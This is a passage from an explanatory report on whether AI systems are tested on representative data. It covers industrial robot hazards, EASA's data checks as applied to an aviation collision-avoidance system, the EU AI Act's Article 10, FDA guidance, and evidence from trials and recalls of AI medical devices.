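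A language model made the 48,276 judgements. On three papers that an expert also rated, it missed 23% of the criteria the expert considered fulfilled, so many scores are probably somewhat too low. For Gemini Robotics 1.5, however, the expert also counted 18 fulfilled criteria. More importantly, the survey measures what developers have documented. A model with no published safety tests may still be safe, but a factory would have no evidence of that. The main literature search ended in October 2025, so the survey also covers few of this year's models.

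### When a failed grasp is dangerous

Success rates don't measure danger. Wang and colleagues warn against treating their scores as safety certification, because the scores leave out how close people are and how hard the arm hits things. Most failed grasps only waste time, but some can hurt someone, for instance when the arm drops a heavy casting or swings a sharp part towards a worker. A completed task can be dangerous too. In *LIBERO-MAX*, an obstacle that suddenly appeared near the arm's path lowered success by only 2 to 8 points, but a run in which the arm hit the obstacle could still count as a success, because the success rate only records whether the arm finished the task.

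Safeguards separate from the learned policy already address much of the risk that an arm will hit someone. Kube and colleagues explain that fast, powerful arms usually work apart from people, while collaborative robots move more slowly, carry lighter loads, and have rounded shapes and contact sensors. An interlocked gate in a fence stops the arm when someone opens it, whatever the policy predicts.

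Such protection doesn't cover every hazard. A limit on contact force may be adequate for a rounded arm but not for one holding a knife, and a fence can't prevent a badly fitted brake part from leaving the factory. If a designer relies on the policy itself to avoid people, the policy becomes a safety function and needs a bound on its dangerous failures per hour, which a 90% success rate in eight places doesn't provide.

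Harmless failures can also increase risk by bringing people into the cell. Suppose an arm makes 60 grasps an hour and fails at 10% of them, and a worker spends a minute inside the fence after each failure. The worker would enter six times an hour and spend six minutes inside, which counts as high exposure under the German insurers' guide to machine safety. If the arm could cause a serious injury that the worker could hardly avoid, the gate's interlock would need performance level e. If the arm failed at only 1% of its grasps, the worker would enter about once every 100 minutes, and level d would be enough.

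## Measuring the match in aviation: a collision-avoidance system

In most of the earlier cases, researchers discovered a mismatch because a system made mistakes. The European aviation regulator, EASA, wants developers to check the data for mismatches before anyone relies on the system. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have tried this with a collision-avoidance system, which tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft.

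### What EASA asks for

In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA expects developers to first write down requirements for their data, including how complete and representative it must be. They then divide the data into training, validation and test sets and check each set against the requirements. This is stricter than the advice of Cappi and colleagues, who don't ask for representative training data.

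To check completeness, developers can divide the operational design domain (ODD) into boxes, one for each combination of conditions, and count the examples in each box. To check representativeness, they must verify that the data are independent samples from the right distribution. For simple quantities such as altitude or time of day, EASA suggests standard statistical tests, including the chi-squared test. It warns that such quantities may not describe camera images in enough depth, because nobody can list every possible background. EASA also wants developers to set their requirements before they choose a test, since otherwise they could pick one that their data happen to pass. Developers must also confirm that the test set covers the whole ODD and that they have evaluated the model on all pairs of parameters.

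The concept paper isn't binding and sets no numerical limit for a mismatch. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation that respond to the EU AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, open for comments until 12 August, which adds further techniques and systems that work without a human present.

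In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not list the second proposal among its recent work. The paper's outline of AI assurance includes controls on representativeness, so the general requirement will probably survive. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows the current phase of the work running until 2027.

### Choosing a target

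To measure a mismatch, developers need a target distribution to compare the data with. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, the German study, proposes a ranking of sources for that target. Developers first look for data from real operations, then data from a representative simulation, then an assumption based on physics, and finally expert judgment or industry standards. If they have none of these, they mark the parameter as undefined. They also record the source of each target so that others can question it.

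The researchers applied this to two neural networks, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and one that gives horizontal advice. The inputs are a few numbers, such as the other aircraft's relative altitude, distance and heading, and the time left until the two aircraft are closest. The researchers had 1.97 million rows of these inputs from earlier simulations, which they had not designed to be representative. Each simulated encounter began about 55 seconds before the closest approach. About 30 seconds before it, the aircraft with the system on board started to avoid the other one, known as the intruder.

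For this demonstration, the researchers based their target distributions on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. They assumed a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for relative altitude and the aircraft's own vertical speed. For everything else, they used a uniform distribution, in which every value is equally common.

Some of these targets are doubtful. A uniform distribution suits the time to closest approach, but matching it is weak evidence that the encounters are realistic. Almost any simulation would match it, because recording at regular intervals produces the same number of rows for every second of the countdown. A uniform distribution is harder to justify for bearing, the direction in which the intruder appears. All the aircraft in the horizontal simulations flew at nearly the same speed, and the fastest intruder would gain only 165 feet in 55 seconds on an aircraft it was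 following. At such speeds, an intruder on a collision course is nearly always ahead or to the side.

Vertical speed depends partly on the system's own advice. The researchers based their target on how aircraft typically fly, but the network had advised many of the climbs and descents in their data. A better target might describe encounters just before the system first gives advice and leave the simulation to produce the rest.

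### Too many rows for the chi-squared test

The chi-squared test divides a parameter's range into k bins and compares the number of rows in each bin with the number the target predicts:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − n·pᵢ)² / (n·pᵢ)

Oᵢ is the number of rows in bin i, pᵢ is the target's share for that bin, and n is the total number of rows. If the data come from the target distribution, χ² is usually close to k − 1. The test rejects the data if χ² is so large that data from the target distribution would produce a value at least that large less than 5% of the time.

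For a mismatch of a given size, χ² grows in proportion to the number of rows, n. Suppose half of all intruders should be above the aircraft and half below. With 1,000 rows, the test rejects the data if the share above reaches about 53.1%. With 1.97 million rows, a share of 50.07% is enough, though such a small mismatch hardly matters in practice. The test rejected every parameter in the German data, even the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly.

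The test is oversensitive partly because the dataset is large, and partly because it assumes that the rows are independent when many come from the same encounter. The overlapping windows in the study of robot safety had the same problem. Using one row from each encounter would make the test less oversensitive, but with enough encounters it would still reject any target that was only approximately right.

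EASA and the aerospace company Collins Aerospace had the opposite problem, too little data, in a trial they published in 2023. They were testing data for a model that predicts how much longer a piece of equipment will last. They compared the time aircraft spent in each phase of flight with normal distributions, using the chi-squared test and three others. According to the German researchers, the dataset was so limited that some bins had few or no expected examples, which made the result less reliable. The test could also reject data that looked like a good match, and the result changed with the significance level. A pass is just as hard to interpret, because the dataset may be too small to reveal a mismatch.

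### Two measures of distance

The German researchers therefore switched from a test of whether there is any mismatch to two measures of its size. The first is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of the data in bin i. The second is Cramér's V, which removes the effect of n from χ²:

V = √(χ² / n) = √(Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ)

Both are zero for a perfect match, and neither grows just because the dataset does. The divergence would be infinite if a bin that should contain data were empty, so the researchers treat each empty bin as if it held one row in a million. EASA prescribes no thresholds, and they proposed their own:

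| Rating | Divergence D | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

A parameter passes if every bin contains at least one row and both measures are within a set tolerance, such as "good" or better. The next table gives the published results. "Range used" is the width of the data's range as a percentage of the width of the ODD's range, so a figure above 100% means that some data lie outside the ODD. Both measures exclude those data.

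| Parameter | Range used | Bins filled | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vertical system* | | | | |
| Relative altitude | 93% | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | 88% | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | 375% | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| *Horizontal system* | | | | |
| Distance | 174% | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
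| Bearing | 100% | 99% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | 100% | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
| Intruder speed | 469% | 100% | 0.044 (excellent) | 0.020 (excellent) |
| Time to closest approach | 273% | 100% | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) |

Relative altitude shows why data that span a range aren't necessarily representative. The data span 93% of the range and fill 90% of the bins, but most rows lie within 500 feet of the aircraft's own altitude. The target distribution is much more spread out, extending up to 2,800 feet above and below the aircraft.

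The failing grade could be due to a fault in either the data or the target. The researchers acknowledge that realistic encounters also cluster at small differences in altitude, and that their target was too broad. A developer could improve the rating by adding thousands of distant intruders, but the data might then resemble real encounters less. The researchers suggest replacing the assumed targets with distributions from operational surveillance data, such as radar recordings.

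### Why the two measures disagree

In the published figures, relative altitude failed on the divergence but was rated good on Cramér's V. The explanation given is that the divergence is very sensitive to empty bins. Empty bins can't be the main reason for the similar disagreement about bearing, because more than 99% of the bearing bins contained data and the few empty ones could add only about 0.05 to a divergence of 1.12.

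Most of the disagreement seems to come from how V was calculated. For small mismatches, D is close to V²/2, so a divergence of 0.0019 for the time to closest approach implies a V of about 0.06, but the published value is 0.006. Most of the published values fit a different formula, √(χ² / (n(k − 1))), which makes V about ten times smaller when there are 100 bins. The study's discussion also describes V as adjusted for the k − 1 degrees of freedom, although the formula given in the study has no such adjustment.

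With the formula as printed, V would be about 1.7 for relative altitude, 2.3 for own vertical speed and 2.8 for bearing, all far above the threshold for failure. These values are approximate because some of the bin counts also look inconsistent, but they suggest the two measures agree on all four mismatched parameters. The rating for distance would also change from excellent to moderate.

The measures can still disagree when the arithmetic is right. Suppose that a parameter has 100 bins and that each should contain 1% of the data:

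| Data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Five bins empty, the rest equally full | 0.41 (poor) | 0.23 (moderate) |
| One bin with 5% of the data, the rest equally full | 0.025 (excellent) | 0.40 (fail) |

The divergence penalises gaps heavily because pᵢ/qᵢ becomes very large when a bin is nearly empty. Cramér's V squares the difference, so it penalises a large surplus in one bin. Using both makes sense because a gap can hide a dangerous failure and a surplus can distort the overall error rate. But the size of the penalty for a gap depends on the arbitrary value assigned to an empty bin. If the researchers had treated an empty bin as holding one row in a trillion instead of one in a million, the divergence in the first row would be 1.10, which is a fail.

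### What an excellent rating allows

The researchers describe their thresholds as guidance, not regulatory limits. The thresholds for V come from conventions that the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed for judging whether an effect is small or large in the behavioural sciences. They are unrelated to the number of errors an aircraft system may make.

The thresholds for V also don't match those for the divergence. If 65% of the intruders in the data are above the aircraft when half should be, the divergence is 0.047, which counts as excellent, but V is 0.30, which counts as poor. With this mismatch, a network that gave wrong advice only about intruders below the aircraft would fail 43% more often in use than in the test.

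Both measures are too lenient for rare conditions. If a condition occurs in one encounter in 1,000 and the data contain no example of it, the divergence is about 0.006 and V about 0.03. Both values are excellent, but in Pai's example of taxiing aircraft, a gap of that size could by itself break the safety target. The rule that every bin must contain a row would catch the gap only if the condition had its own bin, and a single row would then satisfy the rule. The researchers recommend replacing this rule with a minimum number of rows per bin, and setting stricter thresholds for parameters that matter more for safety.

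### Matching one parameter at a time

The German method compares each parameter with its target separately, so it can miss a serious mismatch in how the parameters combine. Suppose the intruder flies level, and consider whether it is below the aircraft and whether the aircraft is climbing. The target spreads encounters evenly over the four combinations of these conditions, but in the data both conditions hold in half the encounters and neither holds in the other half. Each condition on its own still holds in half the encounters, as the target requires, so the method finds no mismatch.

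| | Aircraft climbing | Aircraft descending |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder below | 50% of data (target 25%) | no data (target 25%) |
| Intruder above | no data (target 25%) | 50% of data (target 25%) |

Half of the intruders in the data are below the aircraft and half of the aircraft are climbing, as in the target. Both measures are therefore zero for each condition, which is a perfect score. But the aircraft is moving away from the intruder in every row. A network that gave the wrong advice whenever the aircraft was moving towards the intruder would make no mistakes in this test but would be wrong in half of the target's encounters. If the developer applied Cramér's V to the four combinations instead, the result would be 1.0, which is a clear fail.

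EASA's requirement to evaluate the model on all pairs of parameters would reveal this gap, but not every gap. Three yes/no conditions have eight possible combinations. If a dataset contains equal numbers of the four combinations in which none or exactly two of the answers are yes, every pair of conditions is balanced, but the other four combinations are missing.

In a companion study, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), the same German team requires at least one row for every relevant combination of bins. For the vertical system, they divide relative altitude into 100 bins, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which gives 192,000 combinations. The 1.97 million rows average about ten per combination, but they are not evenly spread. The intruder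 always flew level in these simulations. If its vertical speed also varied over 32 bins, there would be more than six million combinations, about three times the number of rows.

The researchers rule out combinations that physics makes irrelevant. A minute before the closest approach, an intruder at almost any altitude could still become a danger, but a few seconds before it, only one at nearly the same altitude could. Such constraints removed about 60% of the combinations. The method lists any remaining combinations that have no data, so the developer can simulate those encounters and check again.

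The trial by EASA and Collins Aerospace included a simpler check of this kind. It combined only two conditions, mission pattern and operating environment, and the researchers judged coverage by looking at a plot. Stefani and colleagues replace this judgement with a count, which is easier to verify. But having a row of data for every combination doesn't show that the network handles each one correctly.

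Adding encounters to fill gaps can also make the data less representative, because each one changes the proportions. The German plan is to check representativeness, then completeness, and to repeat the process until the data pass both checks. A simpler solution would be to keep the extra encounters and weight the results, as with the crouching workers in a factory.

### When the target itself is uncertain

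Most of these calculations treat the target as known. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues at the University of Warwick devised a method for developers who have only some expert knowledge and a limited number of observations. They tested it on simulated road-vehicle scenarios, but it works for any list of combinations.

First, experts state what share of encounters they expect for each combination. They also decide how much this belief is worth, expressed as a number of observations, n₀. The developer then counts how often each combination occurs in n real encounters and calculates a compromise:

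estimated share = (n₀ · expected share + number observed) / (n₀ + n)

The estimate stays close to the experts' belief when there are few observations and approaches the observed share as their number grows. Since nobody can say exactly how much weight the belief should get, the developer repeats the calculation for the lowest and highest plausible values of n₀.

The researchers compare the result with the test data by the total variation distance, one of two measures they use:

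distance = ½ · Σ |share in test data − estimated share|

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any group of combinations. Unlike the divergence and Cramér's V, it has a direct meaning for safety. If the test encounters within each combination resemble those in operation, the expected error rate in the test differs from the rate in the field by at most this distance.

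To apply the method to the four combinations above, suppose the test data contain 25% of each, as the experts expect. Of 50 real encounters recorded by radar, 20, 10, 5 and 15 fall into the four combinations, respectively. The experts think their belief should count as much as 5 to 20 observations.

| Real encounters recorded | Distance if n₀ = 5 | Distance if n₀ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
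| 500, in the same proportions | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The developer would report a range of 0.14 to 0.18 after 50 encounters and 0.19 to 0.20 after 500. More recordings narrow the range and reduce the influence of a wrong belief.

The range is still too narrow because it doesn't account for chance variation in which encounters were recorded. A combination that accounts for 20 of 50 encounters could have a true share from about 26% to 55%. The Warwick method calculates a full probability distribution for each share, but the published example uses only the averages. A developer could get a range that includes this uncertainty by drawing many sets of shares from those distributions and calculating the distance for each set.

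The published example also makes the match look better than the evidence supports. The distances ranged from 0.001 to 0.005, which the researchers describe as highly representative. But they rise with n₀ almost exactly as they would if the 1,600 test scenarios had been used as the observations. In that case, the estimated target would consist almost entirely of the data under test, and a close match would be guaranteed. The same figures imply a distance of about 0.37 between the test scenarios and the experts' belief. The observations must come from a separate source to be useful, and the Warwick researchers list the overlap between observations and test data as future work.

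Even with separate radar data, the method would work poorly with 192,000 combinations. Most would have no recorded encounters, so the experts' belief would determine the result. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues recommend modelling only the dependencies that matter. For the vertical system, these could be the two that Stefani and colleagues found most important: how the dangerous range of altitudes shrinks as time runs out, and whether the aircraft are moving towards or away from each other.

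### Trials of other methods

EASA also commissioned a wider search for ways to check data. The MLEAP Consortium, made up of Airbus Protect, the French test laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, received €1.475 million from the European Union for two years of work, ending in May 2024. It tried methods first on practice datasets and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

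The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) concludes that no single method or tool is enough. The researchers identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and none of the methods could isolate even some of them. Most had been designed for other purposes, and experts had to interpret their results carefully. Some methods gave useful information about numerical tables or images, but the experiments with speech data produced nothing helpful. The consortium still considered the results encouraging and dismissed few of the methods.

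It also tried two ways of correcting an unbalanced dataset for the drone system. Neither clearly improved the network's performance on new data, although they may have made it more stable. This is one more reason to check whether the model improves when the data's score does, rather than treat a better score as the goal.

Collision avoidance suits all these methods unusually well because the network in the drone system imitates a large table that already contains the right advice for each combination of inputs. A developer can compare the network with the table entry by entry, and needs the deployment distribution mainly to work out how often any errors would occur. EASA normally prefers real test data, but it accepts that developers may test such stand-in models entirely on data from a high-fidelity model. A camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway has no such table, and its developers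 can't list every view of a runway that the camera might capture.

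## What regulators require and what approved medical devices show

EASA gives aircraft developers methods for checking their data. The European Union's AI Act covers far more products but gives much less detail on methods. Its rule on data, Article 10, applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including many medical devices.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 10*, as amended in July 2026, requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. Developers must document their assumptions about what the data represent, look for biases that could affect health or safety, and identify gaps. If a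 system doesn't learn from data, only its test data must meet these standards.

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 did not include the word "sufficiently". It required data to be representative, complete and free of errors, without qualification, and no real dataset could have met that standard. The European Parliament's version had the softer wording by June 2023, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The change made the rule possible to obey, but Article 10 sets no measure of representativeness, no limit for a mismatch and no method for choosing the target distribution.

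Crouching people made up 5% of the test set for the person detector in the first section, but 20% of the people in the factory. By the German aviation researchers' thresholds, that mismatch is "good" on one measure (a divergence of 0.14) and "poor" on the other (a Cramér's V of 0.38). A manufacturer could therefore defend the dataset with the first figure while an inspector rejected it with the second. Judging sufficiency by the effect on safety would make more sense. If the detector may miss at most 3% of people, these data are insufficient, because the test gives a miss rate of 2.45% when the rate in the factory is 6.8%.

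Article 10 also uses the same wording for training and test data. A strict reading would discourage a developer from adding extra images of crouching workers to the training set. But the article allows a combination of datasets to have the required properties, so a developer could argue that a skewed training set and a representative test set comply together. This flexibility is useful, but developers could use it to justify bad data. For example, the pooled X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai covered a wider range of patients than either collection alone, but combining them created the shortcut.

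Labels should also be relevant and representative, according to Recital 67, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A developer who uses hospital bills to label sepsis cases would therefore have to explain why bills are a suitable record of who had sepsis.

For a product sold to hundreds of hospitals, the setting of intended use is about as broad as the manufacturer's description of it, and Article 10 doesn't require a test at each site. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to ensure that the input data they control is also relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty could apply to a hospital that connects a new mammography machine to an old AI system, but the hospital would not have to measure the system's error rate on the new images.

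Checking for bias often requires information that privacy law protects, such as ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gives hospitals and other users the limited permission to use such data that developers of high-risk systems already had. Both groups may use it only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This removes one obstacle to testing a model on small groups of patients, but the new provision for users doesn't require anyone to do such testing.

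### Which products it covers, and from when

Article 10 applies to a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Under the 2026 amendments, AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a system can be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, whatever its stated purpose. A learned policy that moves a robot arm among workers could therefore count as a safety component even if its maker sells it only as a way to pack boxes faster.

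Medical devices remain under the full AI Act, but the amendments moved machinery to a list of products governed by their own laws, which already included aviation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that aviation, EASA's field, keeps its own authorities, but the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
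| 27 July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data when checking for bias |
| January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can replace duties under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 10 for AI in medical devices, and equivalent rules for machinery |

The 2028 date is a year later than the original one. The European Union attributes the delay to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

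Many devices will stay outside Article 10 even after that date. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before then can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but it is unclear whether this includes systems in public hospitals.

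A design can stay the same while the conditions around it change. In Grampian, new software on the mammography machines roughly tripled the recall rate of the breast-screening system Mia, although Mia itself had not changed. Under the exemption for older devices, an update to the machines would not trigger Article 10, but retraining the AI to cope with it might. Manufacturers of these devices therefore have some reason to leave a model alone when they should improve it.

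Article 10 may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to the same list as machinery, which would leave them covered by only a few provisions of the AI Act, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The amendments agreed in May 2026 did not include this move. MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, reports that Parliament supported it but member states' governments prevailed. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm that advises manufacturers, calls the outcome unfortunate.

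The proposal is still pending as part of a wider reform of device law. Parliament's public health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's text. Moving the devices need not weaken the rules on data if device law gains equivalent ones. The amendments require the Commission to write such rules for machinery.

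### Machinery and the missing standards

The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. It is debatable whether this covers a person detector that stops learning before it leaves the factory, as most do. A narrow reading would exclude much of the equipment discussed in the earlier sections on robots, even though a fixed model can fail just as badly when the workers differ from those in its training data.

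The regulation also requires machines with such behaviour to record data about their safety decisions and keep that data for a year. These records could supply some of the detail that robot injury reports lack. But they exist to show authorities that a machine complies, so researchers may never see them.

None of this requires data to be representative. The Commission has to add that requirement, along with the AI Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, in rules that apply by 2 August 2028. For about a year and a half, manufacturers will have to follow the Machinery Regulation without an equivalent of the AI Act's Article 10. They will still have to assess risks, and a competent assessor could ask where the test images came from.

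Standards will probably decide what "sufficiently representative" means in practice. If a company follows a European standard officially recognised for this purpose, its product is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have given the work of writing these standards to a joint committee. Two years after Parliament had adopted the phrase, the head of one of the committee's working groups was still setting out the article's wording for discussion in a talk, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025). Until recognised machinery standards for AI exist, the amendments let machine builders rely on those written for the AI Act.

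The international specification ISO/TS 24971-2 explains how to apply ISO 14971, the usual risk-management standard for medical devices, to machine learning. It offers guidance on data management, bias and testing, with examples of hazards, but doesn't change what ISO 14971 requires. In November 2025, ISO (2025) listed it as under publication after a final vote.

Its advice to set acceptance criteria at the start of development is sound, for the same reason that EASA wants developers to settle requirements before choosing a statistical test. The final draft also accepts artificial patients as test data. Like simulated chatbot users, artificial patients are better for finding failures than for estimating how common those failures are.

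ISO/IEC TS 22440 concerns functional safety, the discipline behind the robot performance levels. It follows a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety that discussed methods without setting requirements. The specification could help a robot maker decide what evidence to collect for a learned detector, but it would not by itself give the maker the legal presumption that a recognised European standard does.

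### Principles and draft guidance in the United States

American regulators rely more on guidance. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good machine-learning practice for medical devices. One is that study participants and datasets should represent the intended patients. Others are that training data should be independent of test data, tests should reflect clinically relevant conditions, and manufacturers should monitor models in use. An international forum of device regulators issued its own version in January 2025. The principles cover the right problems but, like Article 10, set no numerical limits.

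In the same month, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), it covers both what manufacturers should include in an application and how they should design, develop and maintain the device. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA expects training data to reflect the device's intended population. Even final FDA guidance normally makes only nonbinding recommendations, so a manufacturer can propose another way to show that its device works.

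The FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft by early December 2026. The draft received 48 comments, according to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*, and some objected that it covered every kind of AI instead of only advanced ones. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. In April, the head of its device centre said the agency still planned to issue it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is again among the priorities for the new fiscal year.

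The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes that a manufacturer describes in advance and can then make without a new application for each. Such a plan might let the maker of a breast-screening system retrain it for a new mammography machine, using a test and an acceptance limit that the FDA has already reviewed. This suits distribution shift better than an exemption that ends when the design changes, because it lets manufacturers correct a model when the conditions in which it is used change.

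Rules for chatbots and other generative systems are at an earlier stage. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to evaluate these systems before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that a senator has released a draft bill that would give the agency new powers over AI.

### What is known about cleared devices

The public evidence for existing devices is thin. Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They looked in the FDA's summaries, an American catalogue of radiology AI, a trial registry and a database of medical papers.

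| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated mainly on patients' health | 3 | 0.2% |

A prospective trial enrols patients and then follows them, instead of using old records. Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy, and only three used an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life as their main measure.

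ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) reports that only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial, compared with 12 of the 126 heart devices. Nine of the 34 trials enrolled fewer than 100 people, usually too few for a precise estimate of sensitivity, and another 16 enrolled between 100 and 500. Only nine trials reported results for any subgroup of patients, and three did so by race or ethnicity. Almost all the trials excluded children.

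These figures show that a hospital will rarely find a published trial of the device it is thinking of buying. They do not show that the other 1,323 devices are unsafe or that their makers tested them on the wrong data. A retrospective test on every patient who attended ten ordinary hospitals could be more representative than a prospective trial of 80 volunteers. Some devices, such as software that measures an organ in a scan, have little need for a trial with health outcomes. A search can also miss a trial registered under a different product name.

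Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA does not routinely ask for a trial showing that patients benefit. Equivalence to an older product is a weak argument for a machine-learning system, because two products can have the same purpose and similar accuracy in their makers' tests but fail on different patients.

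Two 2025 studies examined the information about test data in the FDA's public summaries. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues found that, of the summaries for 691 devices, 95.5% gave no demographic information and 53.3% didn't give the size of the training set. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 56% of 903 devices, and fewer than a third of those studies gave results by sex. The studies counted different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but in both, the summaries for most devices lacked information that a buyer would need.

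Reporting of test sites has also been poor. In 2021 Wu and colleagues found that 93 of 130 cleared devices had no publicly reported test at more than one site. Zech's pneumonia results show that a high AUC at one hospital may not hold at another, and without a reported multi-site test a buyer can't tell whether it will.

A manufacturer may have collected information that its public summary omits, and the confidential application that the FDA's reviewers see may contain far more. If the manufacturer already has the number of sites, the scanner models, the patients' ages and sexes, and the share of patients with the disease, publishing them would take almost no effort. A hospital could then compare the test population with its own and, where results by group were available, reweight them to match its own patients.

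### What a recall proves

Recalls seem to be a more direct test of whether devices work. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., JAMA Health Forum, 2025) examined 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024 and found that 60 accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

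This is a reason to want better testing, but it doesn't show that unrepresentative data caused the failures. A programming mistake, a faulty sensor or mixed-up patient files can also make a device give a wrong measurement. In the United States, a recall often means a correction, such as a software patch, rather than removing the product from hospitals. To blame the data, an investigator would need to show that the device failed on kinds of patients or images that were rare or absent in its test set, and worked on the common ones.

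The comparison between validated and unvalidated devices has a similar weakness. Companies choose which products to validate, and these may differ from the others in age, purpose and number of users. A widely used device has more chances to reveal a fault. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies accounted for most recalls, which could reflect larger sales as well as weaker testing.

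Even the early timing of recalls is weaker evidence than it looks, because many AI devices are new. If devices entered the market at a steady rate over four years, and each had the same risk of recall in every month after entry, about 44% of their combined time on the market would fall within a device's first year. About 44% of recalls would then come in the first year, even though new devices were no riskier than old ones. The real market grew unevenly and over a longer period, so this example doesn't fully account for the 43%, but a fair comparison has to count recalls per month of use.

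The absence of a recall is even weaker evidence. If a skin-cancer model misses more melanomas on dark skin, each case looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. Someone has to compare miss rates between groups to notice the pattern, and few hospitals have enough cases to do so. Recalls are therefore likely to reveal crashes and wrong measurements much more often than a mismatch between the data and the patients.

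### Trials before approval or monitoring afterwards

Supporters of stricter rules argue that patients should not be the first real test of a device. The first Epic sepsis model was in hundreds of hospitals before outside researchers showed that it missed two-thirds of cases in Michigan. Once a product is selling, its maker has little financial reason to pay for a trial that might embarrass it, so a regulator has the most influence before approval. Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues add that FDA clearance often helps makers sell devices in poorer countries, where nobody may have tested them on local patients. In Germany, TÜV-Verband, which has a commercial interest because it represents companies that carry out independent checks, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such checks could create new risks for patients.

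The opposing argument is that delay also harms patients. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists late access to devices among the problems that the reform of European device law is meant to solve. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that device law already requires a company selling AI for cancer pathology to prove clinical validity and monitor its product, and that a second assessment would add paperwork but no useful safety check. This argument is persuasive where the two assessments require the same evidence, but less so for representativeness, unless device law addresses it as explicitly as Article 10 does.

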